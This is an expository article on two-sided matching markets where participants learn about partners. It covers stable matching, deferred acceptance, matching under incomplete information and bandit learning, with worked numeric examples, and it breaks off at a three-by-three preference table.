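# Matching markets with a trial period: learning about partners before the final match

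## Stable matching when preferences are known, and what a trial period adds

In a matching market, people on two sides have to choose each other. Medical graduates and hospitals form such a market, and so do students and colleges, freelancers and clients, and people looking for a spouse. Economists and mathematicians have studied these markets since the early 1960s, mostly on the assumption that everyone can already rank the possible partners. In practice, people often need a temporary match, an interview or a date before they can do so. Many markets therefore have a trial period, in which participants learn about each other before settling into lasting pairs, their final matches.

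Models of trial periods take most of their vocabulary, and their standard for judging an outcome, from the older theory of known preferences.

### Blocking pairs and deferred acceptance

Suppose each client needs one worker and each worker can serve one client. A matching is a list of who works for whom, possibly with some people left unmatched. A blocking pair is a worker and a client who are not matched with each other but would both prefer to be. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would prefer to be unmatched. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 article, introduced the idea with a student who prefers another college to his own, where that college also prefers him to someone it has admitted. He asks to transfer, the college accepts him and drops the other student, and the original assignment does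 not last.

The market below follows an example from *The Economics of Matching* (Roth 1982). The workers are Ana, Ben and Cal, and the clients are X, Y and Z.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cal | X | Y | Z |
| X | Ana | Cal | Ben |
| Y | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| Z | Ana | Ben | Cal |

Matching Ben with X, Ana with Y and Cal with Z would give two workers their first choice, but Cal and X would block it because each prefers the other to their assigned partner.

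Gale and Shapley's procedure, deferred acceptance, finds a matching that nobody will block. In this example, the workers propose. In the first round, Ana proposes to Y, while Ben and Cal both propose to X. X prefers Cal, so it rejects Ben and holds Cal's offer without yet accepting it. In the second round, Ben proposes to Y, which rejects him because it already holds Ana's offer and prefers her. In the third round, he proposes to Z, which has no other offer. Every client now holds one offer, so the offers become final and Ana is matched with Y, Cal with X, and Ben with Z.

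The same procedure gives a different result when the clients propose. X and Z both propose to Ana, and Y proposes to Cal. Ana keeps X and rejects Z, which then proposes to Ben. This matches Ana with X, Cal with Y, and Ben again with Z. Both matchings are stable. Ana and Cal get their first choices when the workers propose and their second choices when the clients do, and the reverse is true for X and Y.

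### Four results for known preferences

A stable matching always exists because deferred acceptance always ends and always produces one. No worker proposes to the same client twice, so the proposals run out. Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds for n workers and n clients, which is five here. The result is stable because a worker who prefers another client to his final partner must already have proposed to that client and been rejected. The client rejected him for someone better, and the offer it holds never gets worse after that, so it would not take him back. This guarantee depends on the market having two separate sides. Gale and Shapley also considered four boys who must pair up as roommates. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three like the fourth least. Whoever has to room with the fourth boy can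 always persuade one of the others to switch to him, so no stable arrangement exists.

The proposing side also gets its best stable matching. A client is possible for a worker if at least one stable matching pairs them. Suppose that up to some round no worker has lost a possible client, and that X now rejects Ben because it prefers an offer from Cal. All of Cal's possible clients are still open to him, and he likes X best among them. If a stable matching gave X to Ben, Cal would have a client he likes less than X, so he and X would block it. X was therefore never possible for Ben, and by induction no worker ever loses a possible client. Every worker weakly prefers this proposer-optimal stable matching to any other stable one, while every client weakly prefers any other stable matching to it. To see why clients do, suppose X ends up with Cal. If another stable matching gave X a worse worker,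 Cal and X would block it, because X is Cal's best possible client. This also rules out a third stable matching in the example, because Z is both the best and the worst client that Ben can get in a stable matching.

A procedure that works from reported rankings depends on people reporting them honestly. Roth proved that under deferred acceptance no proposer can gain by lying, whatever the others report, and Dubins and Freedman independently reached a related result. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) describes the outcome in a way that makes the reason easier to see. If Ana is left out and the clients propose to the remaining workers, X ends up with Cal, Y with Ben, and Z with nobody. Ana's "menu" consists of every client that ranks her above the worker it got, if any, which here means all three. Deferred acceptance with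 workers proposing gives Ana the client she ranks highest on her menu. Her own report doesn't affect the menu, so an honest report gets her the best client on it. Ben's menu, worked out in the same way, contains only Z, so no ranking he could submit would get him any other client.

Gonczarowski and colleagues proved the difficult step, that this recipe and deferred acceptance give the same partner. They also proved that no slight variation on the usual round-by-round description of deferred acceptance can make it as obvious that participants should rank honestly. That may matter in practice, since participants in such procedures often submit dishonest rankings that cannot help them.

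This protection covers only one side of the market. Roth proved that no procedure that always yields a stable matching makes truth-telling safe for everybody, and the market above is enough to prove it. A stable procedure must produce one of the market's two stable matchings. If it produces the one the workers prefer, X gets Cal, but X can instead report the ranking Ana, Ben, Cal. With workers proposing, X then keeps Ben in the first round and rejects Cal; Cal goes to Y, which drops Ana for him; and Ana goes to X, which prefers her to Cal. This is the only stable matching under the false report, so any stable procedure must produce it. If the procedure instead produces the matching the clients prefer, Ana can report Y, Z, X, which leaves the matching the workers prefer as the only stable one.

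Honesty is hard to secure here because the matching must be stable. If the workers took turns choosing, nobody would have a reason to lie, but the result could have blocking pairs. Roth also showed that, under deferred acceptance, members of the receiving side never gain by lying about their first choice. X's lie is consistent with this, since it keeps Ana at the top of X's list. Roth suggested letting individuals propose and institutions receive. Colleges, for example, rank students largely by grades and exam scores, which leaves them less room to misreport unnoticed.

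### Payments and the pairing of like with like

So far the wage has been a fixed part of each job. If partners can bargain over money, a client can outbid a rival for a worker, and the test for a blocking pair has to allow for that. Shapley and Shubik worked out the theory for this case in *The Assignment Game I* (1971). Let a<sub>ij</sub> be the gain that worker i and client j can make together, u<sub>i</sub> what the worker ends up with, and v<sub>j</sub> what the client ends up with. Partners divide their gain exactly, so u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> = a<sub>ij</sub>. For every other pair, u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> must be at least a<sub>ij</sub>; otherwise the two could leave their partners and both be better off.

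Shapley and Shubik proved that such a division always exists, and that it is possible only when the assignment maximizes the total gain. If another assignment had a larger total gain, at least one pair in it could jointly gain more than the two now receive, and that pair would block. In their example, three people sell houses to three buyers. The best assignment has gains of 8, 6 and 2 thousand dollars, 16 in all. The largest gain any single pair could make is 9, but those two are not matched in the stable outcome. Under one stable division they receive 5.5 and 4 with other partners, a total of 9.5. More than one division is stable, and the sellers' total share ranges from 8 to 12.

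Who pairs with whom then depends on how partners' qualities combine, and Becker (1974) gave the rule in *A Theory of Marriage*. In a simple example, two workers have types 1 and 2, and so do two clients. A type stands for the lasting characteristics that determine what a match is worth, and each pair's output is the product of the partners' types.

| | Client of type 1 | Client of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
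| Worker of type 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker of type 2 | 2 | 4 |

Moving from the type 1 client to the type 2 client raises the type 1 worker's output by 1 and the type 2 worker's by 2. Output is called supermodular when, as here, a better partner adds more to a better worker's output. Pairing like with like yields 4 + 1 = 5, while the mixed pairing yields 2 + 2 = 4. The mixed pairing is unstable at any wages. The two type 2 participants will leave their partners for each other unless their payoffs total at least 4, and the two type 1 participants will do the same unless theirs total at least 1. Meeting both conditions takes 5, but the mixed pairs produce only 4. The stable outcome is therefore assortative matching, which pairs the best with the best and the next best with the next best.

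Assortative matching does not necessarily follow when the best pair is the most productive one. In one of Becker's examples, the better man produces 9 with the better woman and 7 with the other woman, while the weaker man produces 8 and 4. The better woman adds 4 to the weaker man's output but only 2 to the better man's, so total output is greatest when she pairs with the weaker man, at 8 + 7 = 15 rather than 9 + 4 = 13.

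### When people have to learn what a match is worth

All of this assumes that the numbers in the tables are common knowledge, or at least that each participant knows their own row or column. Becker dropped this assumption in the second part of his essay, which took up search, trial marriage and divorce. Eeckhout and Weng (2022) point out that his static model explains well which workers sort into which jobs, but not why they change jobs. To explain those changes, labour economists have relied on models in which the partners learn.

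The basic step in such models is an update of a belief after one observation. Suppose a client thinks that a new worker's skill is worth about 50 points of output a week, give or take 10 (the standard deviation of a bell-shaped belief). One week's output equals skill plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 20. The worker produces 80. Bayes' rule weights the old estimate and the new observation by their precision, which is one divided by the variance: 1/100 for the old estimate and 1/400 for the observation. The observation therefore gets a fifth of the weight, and the new estimate is

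(4/5 × 50) + (1/5 × 80) = 56.

One excellent week moves the client's opinion by six points but only reduces the standard deviation of the belief from 10 to about 8.9, so the client is still nearly as unsure as before. The average of four such weeks would get half the weight in the client's updated belief.

An estimate like this may be wrong. If a second worker has a known skill of 54, the client will now rank the newcomer higher, even though there is about a 41 per cent chance that the newcomer is worse. A matching with no blocking pair under the estimated preferences may therefore have one under the true preferences, and one participant's mistake can harm another. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) gives a case with two clients and two workers in which both workers prefer the same client. Suppose this popular client does slightly better with Dee than with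 Eli, and the other client does far better with Eli. If a few noisy results lead the popular client to rank Eli first, it gets him and does only slightly worse, but the other client is left with Dee and does far worse, despite having judged both workers correctly. Small differences are also slow to detect, because halving the gap between two workers roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart.

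The worker can also influence the estimate. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied a manager whose output is the sum of talent, effort and noise, where employers see only the sum. This creates moral hazard, because poor output may mean low skill or little effort. With the numbers above, five extra points of hidden effort would raise the client's estimate by one point. Holmstrom's employers, however, can work out how hard a manager in that position will try, and they subtract that amount from output before judging talent. The manager still has to make the effort, since anyone who slacks looks less able than they are. This incentive weakens as the employers learn. In the example, a week's output has a weight of 1/5 in the first week, 1/6 in the second and 1/7 in the third, so the same effort improves the manager's reputation less each week. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum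 to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and found that the results are qualitatively unchanged. Much of this depends on employers being able to predict effort, because otherwise they cannot separate it cleanly from skill.

Finally, a trial takes up a week that the client could spend with another partner. Suppose the client could instead hire a familiar worker whose skill is known to be 52. Trying the newcomer, whose expected skill is 50, gives up two points on average. The trial has about a one-in-three chance of raising the estimate of the newcomer's skill above 52, in which case the client switches to the newcomer. Averaged over good and bad results, the option to switch is worth slightly less than one point for every week that follows. If the client makes a lasting choice after the trial, the trial is therefore worthwhile with three weeks of work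 still to come, but not with two. Economists call giving up some output now for information "exploration", and repeated choices of this kind form a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

A single client choosing among slot machines can try any of them, but in a matching market the worker has to agree, and another client may want the same worker that week. In the model of Liu and colleagues, when several clients approach one worker, only the worker's favorite among them gets any output or learns anything.

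This complicates even the result on honesty, which concerns a single report of a settled ranking. If a platform computes a new stable matching every week, a client that always reports its current estimates may never again try a worker who had an unlucky start. The client can therefore benefit from submitting a ranking that differs from its honest opinion of who is best.

The following sections address three questions about markets where people can learn about partners. The first is how the chance to learn changes what people do, including which partners they try. The second is what a stable match means when the rankings behind it are estimates and when a partner's willingness to leave is itself information, as Liu (2023) observes in *Matching with Incomplete Information*. The third is which results for known preferences still hold: that a stable matching exists, that proposers get their best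 stable matching and can safely report their true preferences, and that supermodular output leads similar types to match.

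## A labour market where employers learn by watching who stays

Once a client has worked with someone for a while, it knows how good that worker is. It knows much less about its rivals' workers, whom it must judge before trying to poach one. Liu, Mailath and colleagues defined stability for such a market in *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information* (2013, published in *Econometrica* in 2014). In their model, everyone knows the clients' types and can see who works for whom and at what payment. Workers also know their own types, but each client knows only its own worker's type.

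A client in this market may not know whether it belongs to a blocking pair, because it is unsure what the worker is like. It can infer something from the worker's wish to join it and from the fact that nobody else has moved.

### How client 4 works out whom to poach

Liu works through an example in his survey of the field. Three clients have types 2, 4 and 5, and the three workers, here called Ina, Jon and Kim, have types 1, 3 and 2. Everyone knows there is one worker of each type from 1 to 3. A pair's output is the product of its two types, and each side gets half. Either side may then pay the other an additional amount.

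| | Client 2 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Ina | Jon | Kim |
| Worker's true type | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Payment to the worker | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Worker's payoff | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Client's payoff | 1 | 4 | 7 |

If the types were public, this arrangement would not last. Kim and client 4 could produce 8 together, but at present they get 3 and 4, a total of 7. If Kim moved to client 4 and gave the client half a point, she would have 3.5 and the client 4.5. No other pair could gain by leaving.

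Client 4 knows that Jon is type 3, so Kim could be type 2 or type 1. It hesitates because if she is type 1, it would get only 2.5 from her under the same deal, compared with the 4 it gets with Jon. It can't work out her type from her wish to move, because a type 1 worker would be even keener to move. She would get 1.5 at client 4 and only 0.5 at client 5.

It can make progress by asking what else would be true if Kim were type 1. Ina would then have to be type 2, and the market would look like this:

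| | Client 2 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Ina | Jon | Kim |
| Worker's supposed type | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Output | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Payment to the worker | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Worker's payoff | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Client's payoff | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

In this market, client 5 would know that it had the worst of the three workers and that anyone else was at least type 2. It could offer Ina a job with no payment either way. She would get 5 instead of 2, and client 5 would get at least 5 instead of 4.5, so it would have poached her even without knowing her exact type. But Ina still works for client 2, so Kim cannot be type 1, and client 4 can safely poach Kim.

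This reasoning works only if the arrangement has lasted long enough for employers to learn from its survival. Liu, Mailath and colleagues imagine a labour market that opens repeatedly with the same pairs and payments. After the market opens once and Ina does not move, client 4 can rule out the second table. The next time the market opens, client 4 makes Kim an offer.

### The stable set

The general definition repeats client 4's reasoning until it yields nothing more. Let an outcome consist of the pairs, the payments and the workers' true types, and let Σ<sub>0</sub> be the set of all outcomes in which nobody would rather be alone. A worker and a client block an outcome, relative to a set Σ, if there is a payment at which the worker gains and the client gains under every list of workers' types that it still considers possible. A list remains possible if it meets three conditions:

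- the same pairs and payments, combined with that list, form an outcome in Σ;
- the list gives the client's own worker the type that the client has observed;
- the worker in question would want to make the move if the list were true.

Removing every outcome that some pair blocks relative to Σ<sub>0</sub> leaves a smaller set, Σ<sub>1</sub>. Clients can now dismiss more lists, so more pairs can block, and removing the outcomes they block leaves Σ<sub>2</sub>. The stable set Σ<sub>∞</sub> contains the outcomes that remain after every round. In the example, the second table is removed in the first round, and the first table is removed in the second round.

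Every outcome that is stable when types are public belongs to this set. The true list of types always meets the three conditions, so a client that gains under every possible list also gains under the true one. Any pair that blocks under uncertainty would therefore also block if types were public. Shapley and Shubik proved that a stable outcome exists when types are public, so the new stable set is never empty.

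But it is often larger, and some of the additional outcomes treat equal workers unequally. In one of the paper's examples, with the numbers halved to match those above, two clients both have type 2, and each of two workers may have type 1 or 2. Both workers are in fact type 2, but one is paid 1 and the other 2. If types were public, the client with the expensive worker would hire the cheap one for, say, 1.5. With hidden types, the client doesn't make this offer, because a type 1 worker would also accept it and leave the client with a loss. Waiting doesn't help, because the arrangement would be stable even with public types if the cheap worker were type 1, so the client can't rule out that possibility by seeing the arrangement last.

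### When the stable outcomes are efficient

Workers may end up in the right jobs whether or not they are underpaid. Liu, Mailath and colleagues proved that every stable outcome maximizes total output if better types raise both sides' payoffs, and if the pair's output and the worker's share of it before payments are both strictly supermodular. Stable outcomes are then assortative, as in Becker's model with known types.

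The proof relies on a better client's ability to attract only good workers by offering lower pay. Suppose that in the first table Kim paid client 5 only 1 instead of 2, which would leave client 5 with 6. Client 5 could then offer Jon a payment of 0.75, less than the 2 he gets from client 4. Jon would accept if he were type 3, because he would have 8.25 instead of 8. He would refuse if he were type 2, because he would have 5.75 instead of 6, or type 1, because he would have 3.25 instead of 4. If Jon accepted, client 5 could be sure he was type 3 and would end up with 6.75.

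Such an offer is possible only if the client and worker can set their own payment. When types are public, posted prices can support all the stable outcomes and no others. When types are hidden, posted prices can still support every stable outcome, but they can also support some unstable ones, because a client that must take the going price cannot choose a price that only good workers would accept.

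The screening fails if all types of worker value the better client equally. In another example from the paper, a worker gets the sum of the two types and a client gets the product. Lou, whom everyone knows to be type 2, works for client 2. Max works for client 1 and could be type 1 or type 3. He is type 3, so exchanging the two workers would raise the total by 1. But moving to client 2 is worth exactly 1 to Max whatever his type, so client 2 cannot find a payment that only a type 3 worker would accept. The arrangement would be stable with public types if Max were type 1, so client 2 never learns that he is type 3.

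The answer is also clear when output is submodular, meaning that a better partner adds less to a better worker than to a worse one. Stable outcomes then match the best with the worst, and they are efficient as long as every possible pair produces a positive total.

The stable outcomes are sometimes exactly the same as when workers' types are public. This happens if the supermodular conditions hold, there are as many workers as clients, everyone knows how many workers have each type but not which workers, and either no two clients or no two workers share a type. When the clients' types all differ, each worker's job reveals his type because the matching is assortative, and when the workers' types all differ, the payments reveal them. The paper also shows that payoffs are close to those for public types when clients are only slightly unsure about the workers, so the older theory remains a reasonable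 approximation in markets where people know each other fairly well.

### How a market could get there

The stable set contains arrangements that could last, but its definition does not specify how a market would reach one. In *Learning by matching*, Chen and Hu (2020) described how a market can do this through a process in which clients update their information as pairs form and break up.

A partition represents what a client knows by grouping together the possible lists of types that the client cannot tell apart. Listing the types of Ina, Jon and Kim in that order gives six possible lists. Client 4 can see only Jon's type, so its partition has three groups: 1-3-2 with 2-3-1, 1-2-3 with 3-2-1, and 2-1-3 with 3-1-2. Since Jon is type 3, client 4 knows that the true list is in the first group.

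A state of the market consists of the pairs, the payments, the true types and every client's partition. It is stable if nobody would rather be alone, no pair blocks given what the clients know, and nobody learns anything from the absence of a block. To check the last condition, one determines for each list whether some pair would block if that list were true. The first table in the example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Some pair would block under 2-3-1 and none would under 1-3-2, so the absence of a block splits client 4's group in two.

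The process can start from any pairs and any information. If no pair blocks, clients infer what they can from that. If some pairs block, one is chosen at random, and its members leave their partners and match at a payment that suits both. The client then sees its new worker's type, and everyone else learns from the fact that both were willing to move. These steps repeat until the market reaches a stable state, and Chen and Hu proved that it does so with probability one. The version of the theorem in *Learning by Matching* (Chen and Hu, 2018), a talk on the same work, assumes that payments come in whole units of money.

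The proof first shows that learning has to stop. Clients never forget, and each discovery splits at least one group of lists, which can happen only so many times because the number of lists is finite. The second step shows that, while nobody is learning, a well-chosen series of blocks can make the market stable. Chen and Hu start with a set of participants among whom no pair blocks, add one more person, and let those who lose their partners rematch within the set until it again has no blocking pair or someone makes a new discovery. A finite series of moves therefore leads from any state to a stable one. A process that gives every blocking pair some chance will eventually follow such a series, much as a coin tossed forever will eventually show ten heads in a row. Because payments are in whole units of money, only a finite number are possible, so the chance of success cannot shrink towards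 zero as the process goes on.

In 1990, Roth and Vande Vate proved the corresponding result for known preferences. Neither theorem implies that the market will settle quickly, and people in laboratory markets often fail to reach a stable matching.

The process leads to the same outcomes as the earlier definition, since an outcome belongs to the stable set of Liu, Mailath and colleagues exactly when some set of partitions makes it a stable state. Clients also remain cautious, as they were under that definition. In an example from the talk, Chen and Hu consider one client and one unemployed worker who would gain 1 from the job whatever his type. The client would gain 1 from a good worker and lose 1 from a bad one. The worker is good, but the client never hires him and so never learns his type.

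A single trial would solve this problem, but whether the market holds one depends on how clients respond to uncertainty. In a model by Lazarova and Dimitrov, which Liu contrasts with Chen and Hu's, a worker and a client match whenever both would gain under at least one possibility they cannot rule out. They then see each other's types, and bad matches break up while good ones last. If the process ends, the final matching is one that would be stable if types were public, and Lazarova and Dimitrov give conditions under which it does end. Participants go through many disappointing matches along the way, and stability alone does not measure what they lose in them.

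### Adding probabilities

In the models so far, clients consider only which types are possible, so a client that is 99 per cent sure of a worker's type behaves like one that is 1 per cent sure. *Stability and Bayesian Consistency in Two-Sided Markets* (Liu 2020) uses the probabilities of types as well. Everyone starts with the same probabilities for the workers' types and knows which outcome the market produces for each list of types. When clients see the actual outcome, they rule out the lists that would have led to a different one and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. A client uses the resulting belief, which Liu calls the on-path belief, to decide whether its present match is better than none. When a worker and a client consider matching with each other instead, the client updates again, given that the worker would gain from the move. This off-path belief determines whether the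 two will block.

The survey extends the approach to markets in which both sides have hidden types, and shows with a tiny example why the second update matters. One worker and one client are each "high" or "low" with equal probability, and no payments are possible. Both get 0 if they stay apart. If they match, the worker gets the first number and the client the second:

| | High client | Low client |
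|---|---|---|
| High worker | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Low worker | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Suppose a worker and a client never match, whatever their types, and each continues to think that the other is equally likely to be high or low. A high worker would like to match, but a high client refuses because an equal chance of 1 or −2 gives an expected payoff of −0.5. If beliefs are unrestricted, this outcome counts as stable.

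But the client has overlooked that only a high worker would propose the match, since a low worker would lose 2 by matching. Liu's condition of weak consistency requires each side to take into account that the other would gain from the move. A high client then knows the worker is high and accepts. Under this condition, the only stable arrangement is that the two match when both are high and stay apart otherwise.

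Weak consistency is not always enough. If both sides get 1 when both are high and −2 in every other case, even a high worker expects −0.5 from matching. Neither side wants to propose, so neither learns from a proposal, and the two can stay unmatched forever. Liu points out that a high worker could tell the client that she is high and suggest matching if the client is high too. The client has reason to believe her, because a low worker would lose by matching with a high client. Strong consistency rules out arrangements that such a conversation would upset. When only one side has hidden types, the two conditions are equivalent.

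Liu (2022), in *Stability and Efficiency of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, also recovered a form of efficiency. It applies when, on one side of the market, what people gain by changing partners does not depend on anyone's hidden type. The other side then learns nothing from their willingness to move and can keep its existing beliefs. Under weak consistency, someone who sees a stable outcome and updates their beliefs cannot find another way to pair people that has a higher expected total surplus.

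Max's case fits this description, since moving to client 2 is worth 1 to him whatever his type, and the two theories give different results for it. Client 2 now gets 4. With a payment of almost 1 from Max, hiring him would give it almost 7 if he is type 3 and almost 3 if he is type 1. A client that maximizes its expected payoff will therefore hire him if it thinks the chance of type 3 is above one in four. In the prior-free theory of Liu, Mailath and colleagues, the current arrangement is stable even if that chance is 99 per cent.

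Liu objects that a theory without probabilities leaves the central question about uncertainty unaddressed, and that it allows clients to hold fears that cannot all be justified. Suppose a worker cares only about pay and is one of two types. Client 1 gets 2 from either type, client 2 gets 5 from the second type and nothing from the first, and client 3 gets 5 from the first type and nothing from the second. If clients 2 and 3 agree on the odds, at least one of them expects 2.5 or more and can outbid client 1. If each assumes that the worker is the type that gives it nothing, neither makes an offer, and the worker stays with client 1.

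Liu, Mailath and colleagues defend the prior-free approach by arguing that an outside analyst cannot learn from the market what a client believes, and so should reject an outcome only when a pair would certainly break it. They do not claim that clients assume the worst. Their stable set therefore contains every outcome that cannot be ruled out, and they leave a theory of beliefs to later work. The Bayesian version makes sharper predictions, but it requires all clients to start from the same probabilities and to know how types translate into outcomes. These assumptions are easier to accept in an old market with a long public record than in a new one.

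Liu helped write both of the theories in dispute. Chen and Hu have since added probabilities to their process too, so the Bayesian version now has a similar account of how a market might reach stability.

### Honest reports

A platform or clearing house could try to avoid this guesswork by asking participants what they know. In 1989 Roth studied markets in which people know their own preferences but not those of others, and found that under deferred acceptance the proposing side still loses nothing by being honest.

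Much of the rest fails when people are unsure of each other's preferences. With known preferences, receivers may lie under deferred acceptance, but as long as the proposers are honest, every equilibrium still produces a matching that is stable under the true preferences. Roth showed that no procedure can guarantee this under this uncertainty. As Liu, Mailath and colleagues summarize the result, any procedure will sometimes fail to pair two people who both know they would rather be together.

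Liu's survey describes several more recent results. Ehlers and Massó found that if everyone on one side always ranks the other side in the same way, honesty on both sides is an equilibrium of any procedure that yields stable matchings. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2022) concluded that several well-known properties of stable matching can fail under deferred acceptance even when only the proposers' preferences are uncertain. Arnosti, Immorlica and Lucier (2015), in *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments*, studied groups that bypass the clearing house and sign binding contracts among themselves. No group can profit from this if preferences are known and the clearing house picks a stable matching, but when people are unsure of others' preferences, every procedure is vulnerable to such contracts.

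In these studies, people know what they want. Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Two-sided matching with interdependent values*, study colleges that have to judge applicants on partial evidence, where one college's evidence would be useful to another. They note that top law schools tend to wait until a candidate has offers from several other schools before making their own. In their model, colleges report their evidence to a mediator, who proposes a matching. Each college can then drop a student or make an offer to a new one. A mechanism is stable if colleges report honestly and accept the proposed matching.

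If everyone sees the whole matching, such a mechanism may not exist. The proof uses two colleges with one place each and three students, all of whom prefer college 1. Each college has a good or a bad signal about each student, and the difficulty arises when exactly one student has two good signals. If the mediator sends this student to college 1, college 2 has a reason to hide its good signal, in the hope that college 1 will take someone else. If the mediator sends the student to college 2, college 1 can infer from the published matching that college 2's signal was good and will lure the student away. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a lottery does not solve the problem either.

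If all students rank the colleges alike and each college learns only its own match, a stable mechanism exists. The top college gets the students who look best on its own evidence. The next college gets the best of the rest, judged on its own evidence and on what the top college's choice reveals, and so on down the ranking. No college's match depends on the reports of colleges below it, so its match reveals nothing about their evidence that could make it prefer different students. If students rank the colleges differently, a stable mechanism may not exist even when each college learns only its own match.

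This is consistent with the finding that the stable set is never empty. Liu, Mailath and colleagues ask which matchings would last once formed, while Chakraborty and colleagues also require a procedure that gets colleges to reveal what they know. A visible matching allowed client 4 to discover Kim's type and correct an inefficient arrangement, but it also gives colleges a reason to withhold their evidence. A platform that depends on its clients' private assessments may therefore do better not to show clients each other's matches.

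### Surprises

In all of these models, people can list the types a partner might have, even if they do not know which one is real. Schipper and Zhang (2025), in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc*, drop that assumption. In their model, life with a partner can bring experiences that neither person had thought of, and these can change what people want. Someone who has never considered living abroad may discover through a spouse's job that they love it, and then prefer a different kind of spouse. Clients in the earlier models could rule out types because they knew all the possibilities in advance, but people cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of.

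Couples in this model may divorce and rematch, and the new match may surprise them again. Schipper and Zhang nevertheless showed that a decentralized process of rematching converges to "self-confirming" and "flirt-proof" outcomes. In these outcomes, people's matches no longer surprise them, and no conversation with someone else's partner would reveal a reason to leave.

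## Repeated trial matches with noisy results

In the models of Liu, Mailath and colleagues and of Chen and Hu, a client learns a worker's type as soon as the two work together. A client usually learns less from a real trial, so it may have to try the same worker many times before it can rank her. Each client then faces its own bandit problem, and these problems are linked because a worker can serve only one client at a time.

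### Five women, five men and 30,000 rounds of dating

In *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*, Das and Kamenica (2005) simulated a small dating market of this kind. In every round, women ask men out, and each person on a date receives the other's true value plus noise. All women value the men at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and all men value the women in the same way. Staying single has a value of 0. The only stable matching is therefore assortative.

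Das and Kamenica compared three ways of arranging the dates. In the first, everyone submits a ranking in each round and a matchmaker runs deferred acceptance with the women proposing. In the second, each woman asks out one man, and each man sees all his offers before choosing, as he could by e-mail. In the third, offers arrive one at a time, as if by telephone, and a man must answer each one before he knows whether a better one is coming.

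The daters estimate a partner's value by averaging the results of their past dates with that person. Without a matchmaker, a woman also estimates how likely each man is to accept, giving a weight of 0.05 to his latest answer and 0.95 to her previous estimate. She usually asks the man for whom value times probability is highest. For example, she would favor a man of value 7 who accepts nine requests in ten, for a score of 6.3, over a man of value 10 who accepts one in ten, for a score of 1. She sometimes explores by choosing at random, but less often over time.

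The table shows how often the final matching was stable across 500 simulations of 30,000 rounds each. A higher exploration setting means more random choices early on.

| Exploration setting | Matchmaker | All offers at once | One offer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |

Early exploration therefore helps, but the way offers are made matters more. Noise in the results of the dates has surprisingly little effect. When Das and Kamenica quadrupled the noise, with simultaneous offers and exploration set at 0.4, the share of stable outcomes fell only from 66 to 60 per cent.

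Most of the instability comes from the estimates of who will say yes, because these go out of date as other people learn. In one simulation, the second-best man was seeing the best woman and turned everyone else down, so the other women learned not to ask him. When the best woman discovered she could do better, she left, and each of the other men moved up to a slightly better woman. Nobody thought to ask the second-best man, and he ended up with the worst woman.

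Optimism, a second kind of patience, guards against this. In further simulations where offers arrived one at a time, daters started out assuming that every request would succeed, and this confidence steadily faded. They kept trying for the best partner until they settled for someone of their own rank. Stable outcomes became more common at every level of exploration, although daters lost payoffs while they held out. The two kinds of patience did not combine well. Among optimistic daters, more exploration made stable outcomes less likely, up to an exploration setting of 0.6. A few random dates are enough to learn what partners are worth, and further random requests make it harder to judge who will accept.

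These results describe daters who follow one particular rule. Das and Kamenica could not compute what fully rational daters would do, though they expected daters who were patient enough to reach a stable matching.

### Regret and two ways to learn

In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, Liu and colleagues proved guarantees where earlier work had relied on simulation. In their main model, clients have to learn how much they value each worker, while workers already know how they rank the clients. In each round, a client that gets a worker receives a reward of that worker's average value to it plus noise, and a client whose request fails receives nothing.

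They measure performance by regret. Let μ be a client's average reward from its partner in some stable matching. Its regret after n rounds is

n × μ − (its expected total reward over the n rounds).

The market may have several stable matchings, so a client's regret depends on which stable partner is used as the benchmark. Its best stable partner sets a stricter standard than its worst. Regret can be negative against either, because during the learning phase a client may be matched with a better worker than any stable matching would give it. A procedure does well if regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds n, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

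The first procedure is to explore and then commit. A platform rotates the clients so that each tries every worker h times and no two try the same worker at once. It then runs deferred acceptance once, with the clients proposing, and keeps the result. A larger h adds regret during exploration, but the chance of a harmful mistake in the rankings falls exponentially with h. If Δ is the smallest gap that matters between a client's best stable partner and a worse worker, an h of roughly (4/Δ²) × log n balances these two effects. Regret against the best stable partner then grows with log n.

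However, the platform can choose h this way only if it knows in advance how long the market will last and how large the smallest gap is. This method also makes clients keep trying workers who are obviously unsuitable.

The second procedure avoids both problems by ranking workers on optimistic estimates. Each client takes a worker's average so far and adds an allowance for uncertainty,

√(3 log t / 2T),

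where t is the current round and T is the number of times the client has tried that worker. In round 1,000, a worker with ten trials gets an allowance of about 1.02, and one with a hundred trials gets about 0.32. The platform runs deferred acceptance on these rankings in every round. If everyone ranks in this way, which a client may have reasons not to do, regret against the *worst* stable partner grows with log n.

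The guarantee does not extend to the best stable partner. Liu and colleagues show why with a market of three clients, here called U, V and W, and three workers, here called Nia, Oto and Pia.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Nia | Oto | Pia |
| V | Oto | Nia | Pia |
| W | Pia | Nia | Oto |
| Nia | V | W | U |
| Oto | U | V | W |
| Pia | W | U | V |
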